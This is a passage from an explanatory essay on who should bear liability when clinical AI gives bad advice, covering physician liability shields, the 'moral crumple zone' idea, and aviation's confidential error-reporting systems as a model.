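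Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally support making developers and vendors responsible for monitoring how systems perform, because faults in opaque systems are hard to find. This would also reduce the hospitals' own burden. AdvaMed, the device makers' group, opposes monitoring requirements that add work regardless of a product's risk. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, who studies the role of algorithms in society, says courts are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does.

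### Would a shield make doctors careless?

One objection to shielding doctors from liability is that a doctor who can't lose a lawsuit has less reason to check the AI's advice. A busy clinic may stop doing a three-minute check if it is unpaid and has no legal benefit.

A natural experiment suggests that this fear can be exaggerated. For decades, active-duty members of the US armed forces could not sue over negligent care in military hospitals, while their families could. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found suggestive evidence that hospitals spent about 5% less on inpatients who couldn't sue, with no measurable harm to their health. Doctors have other reasons to be careful, including concern for their patients and their reputations. But the study concerned ordinary treatment, where a careless doctor can usually see the results, and accepting a plausible AI recommendation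 without checking it leaves much less evidence of carelessness.

The AMA's version of a liability shield protects a physician who uses a product "as intended", so her protection would depend heavily on the vendor's instructions. If they require her to verify every output independently, a missed error may mean that she didn't use the product as intended, and she could lose the protection when she needs it. If the instructions don't include checking, she could approve everything unread and still be protected.

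A shield would also fit badly with the FDA's exemption for software that lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. If the clinician is no longer liable for failing to check, and a licence protects the vendor as in Alabama, a patient could be harmed by advice that no regulator reviewed, and nobody would have to compensate them. A shield is therefore easier to defend if lawmakers first make the developer or the hospital liable for the same injury.

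A narrower rule could protect a physician only if she made the checks that her patient's condition and the available time allowed. She would be protected if the program relied on a laboratory result she couldn't see, but not if she overlooked a child's weight of 41 kilograms on her own screen. Negligence law should already require roughly this, so the rule's main advantage would be that she would know the standard in advance.

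### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator can take the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only whether the valve had received power to open. Early accounts blamed the operators for misreading the situation, although the panel was misleading. A clinician who acts on advice drawn from an outdated record is in a similar position.

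Research on AI in medicine supports this. Bettelheim quotes Johns Hopkins University researchers who wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people see the operator as controlling the technology. They noted that people consistently regard physicians as more liable than vendors, health systems or regulators.

Blaming the operator is sometimes partly right. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been watching her phone and that Uber had done too little to keep its drivers attentive. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had failed at her job, but Uber had assigned her a task that people are known to do badly, monitoring an automated system. A rule that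 requires human oversight of AI in a clinic can put clinicians in the same position.

### How aviation keeps hearing about mistakes

Fear of blame also discourages people from reporting errors. To address this problem in aviation, the United States has let pilots, controllers and others send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. NASA runs the system, so the reports don't go straight to the FAA, which can punish the people who write them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it has learned.

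A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a licence suspension if the FAA has not found another violation by her in the past five years. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. EU law also protects people who report aviation incidents, except in cases like wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

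Neither system stops an injured passenger from claiming compensation. On most international flights, a treaty called the Montreal Convention requires the airline to pay up to roughly $200,000 in damages to a passenger injured in an accident, even if no one was negligent. The airline must also pay damages above that amount unless it proves it was not at fault. A passenger therefore has little need to prove a particular pilot was careless, and the pilot has less reason to hide a mistake.

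The protection has limits in practice. After the 2001 near miss over Japan described earlier, Japanese courts convicted two controllers of professional negligence. In the Überlingen collision case, prosecutors looked beyond the controller on duty, and a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic company Skyguide, including managers.

US medicine has a partial equivalent in a 2005 federal law that lets hospitals send error reports to approved safety organisations. Patients' lawyers generally can't use those reports in court, but patients can still sue over the error and use the medical record as evidence. A physician who followed bad AI advice may therefore still prefer not to report the error, especially if her notes don't mention the AI.

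Protected reporting would address some of doctors' complaints without the main drawback of a liability shield, because injured patients could still claim compensation. To be useful for AI, a report would have to record the software version, the inputs, the advice and what the clinician did with it, and reach the developer and other hospitals that use the same tool. Even then, they could learn about a fault but not how common it is, since nobody knows how many clinicians saw the same mistake and did not report it.
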